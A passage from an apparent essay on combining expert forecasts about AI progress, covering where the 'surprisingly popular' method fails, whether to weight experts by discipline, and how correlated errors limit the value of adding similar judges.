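The method also fails when people misjudge their colleagues for some other reason. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 83% rejected the statement that scaling would be enough, against a predicted 53%, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer. The gap probably reflects how vocal the supporters of scaling were, not special knowledge among the sceptics. A reader who treated it as extra evidence would have become more confident, a few months before ChatGPT, that scaling had limits. The survey's statement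 was so sweeping that the sceptics may still be right, but the method would have favoured their answer even if they were wrong.

An organiser also has to trust people's predictions of how others will answer. Someone who wants "AGI by 2030" to win could give that answer and predict that few others will. Paying people for accurate predictions, as the digital-minds survey did, makes this more costly.

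### Weighting by discipline

Giving computer scientists more weight than economists would change the combined forecast little if LEAP is typical. If computer scientists expected AI to assist with 20% of work hours in 2030 and economists 16%, equal weights would give 18%, and giving computer scientists three-quarters of the weight would give 19%. The middle half of LEAP's experts ranged from 9% to 30%, so the choice of which economist to ask matters far more than how much weight economists get as a group.

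In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues see reasons not to weight people by measures other than performance, such as self-ratings, colleagues' ratings and citations. Weighting people by their discipline seems no better. AI specialists have a better record than superforecasters on benchmark scores, which might justify giving them some extra weight on that kind of question, but the comparison did not include economists.

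Another possible reason to mix disciplines is that their members may make different mistakes. If judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a discipline and 0.4 between disciplines, eight judges from one discipline count as 1.5 independent judges. Even an unlimited number from that discipline would count as only 1.7, while four from each of two disciplines count as 1.8. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result by Robin Hogarth, that adding experts who lower the average correlation can be worth more than adding the most accurate individuals.

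LEAP gives some reason to doubt that this gain is large for AI. If economists shared mistakes that computer scientists didn't make, the two groups' average forecasts should differ, and they barely do. So errors are correlated about as strongly between disciplines as within them. However, the panel's design may understate the differences, and biologists or neuroscientists might make different mistakes.

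Specialists from different disciplines can still contribute by answering different parts of a question. For a forecast of economic growth, an organiser could ask AI researchers how likely rapid progress is and ask economists how much growth would follow.

If the neuroscientist has time to ask only one more person about learning from few examples, a second neuroscientist who has measured how quickly this year's models learn a new game would probably tell her more than an economist who has read the same articles her friends have read.
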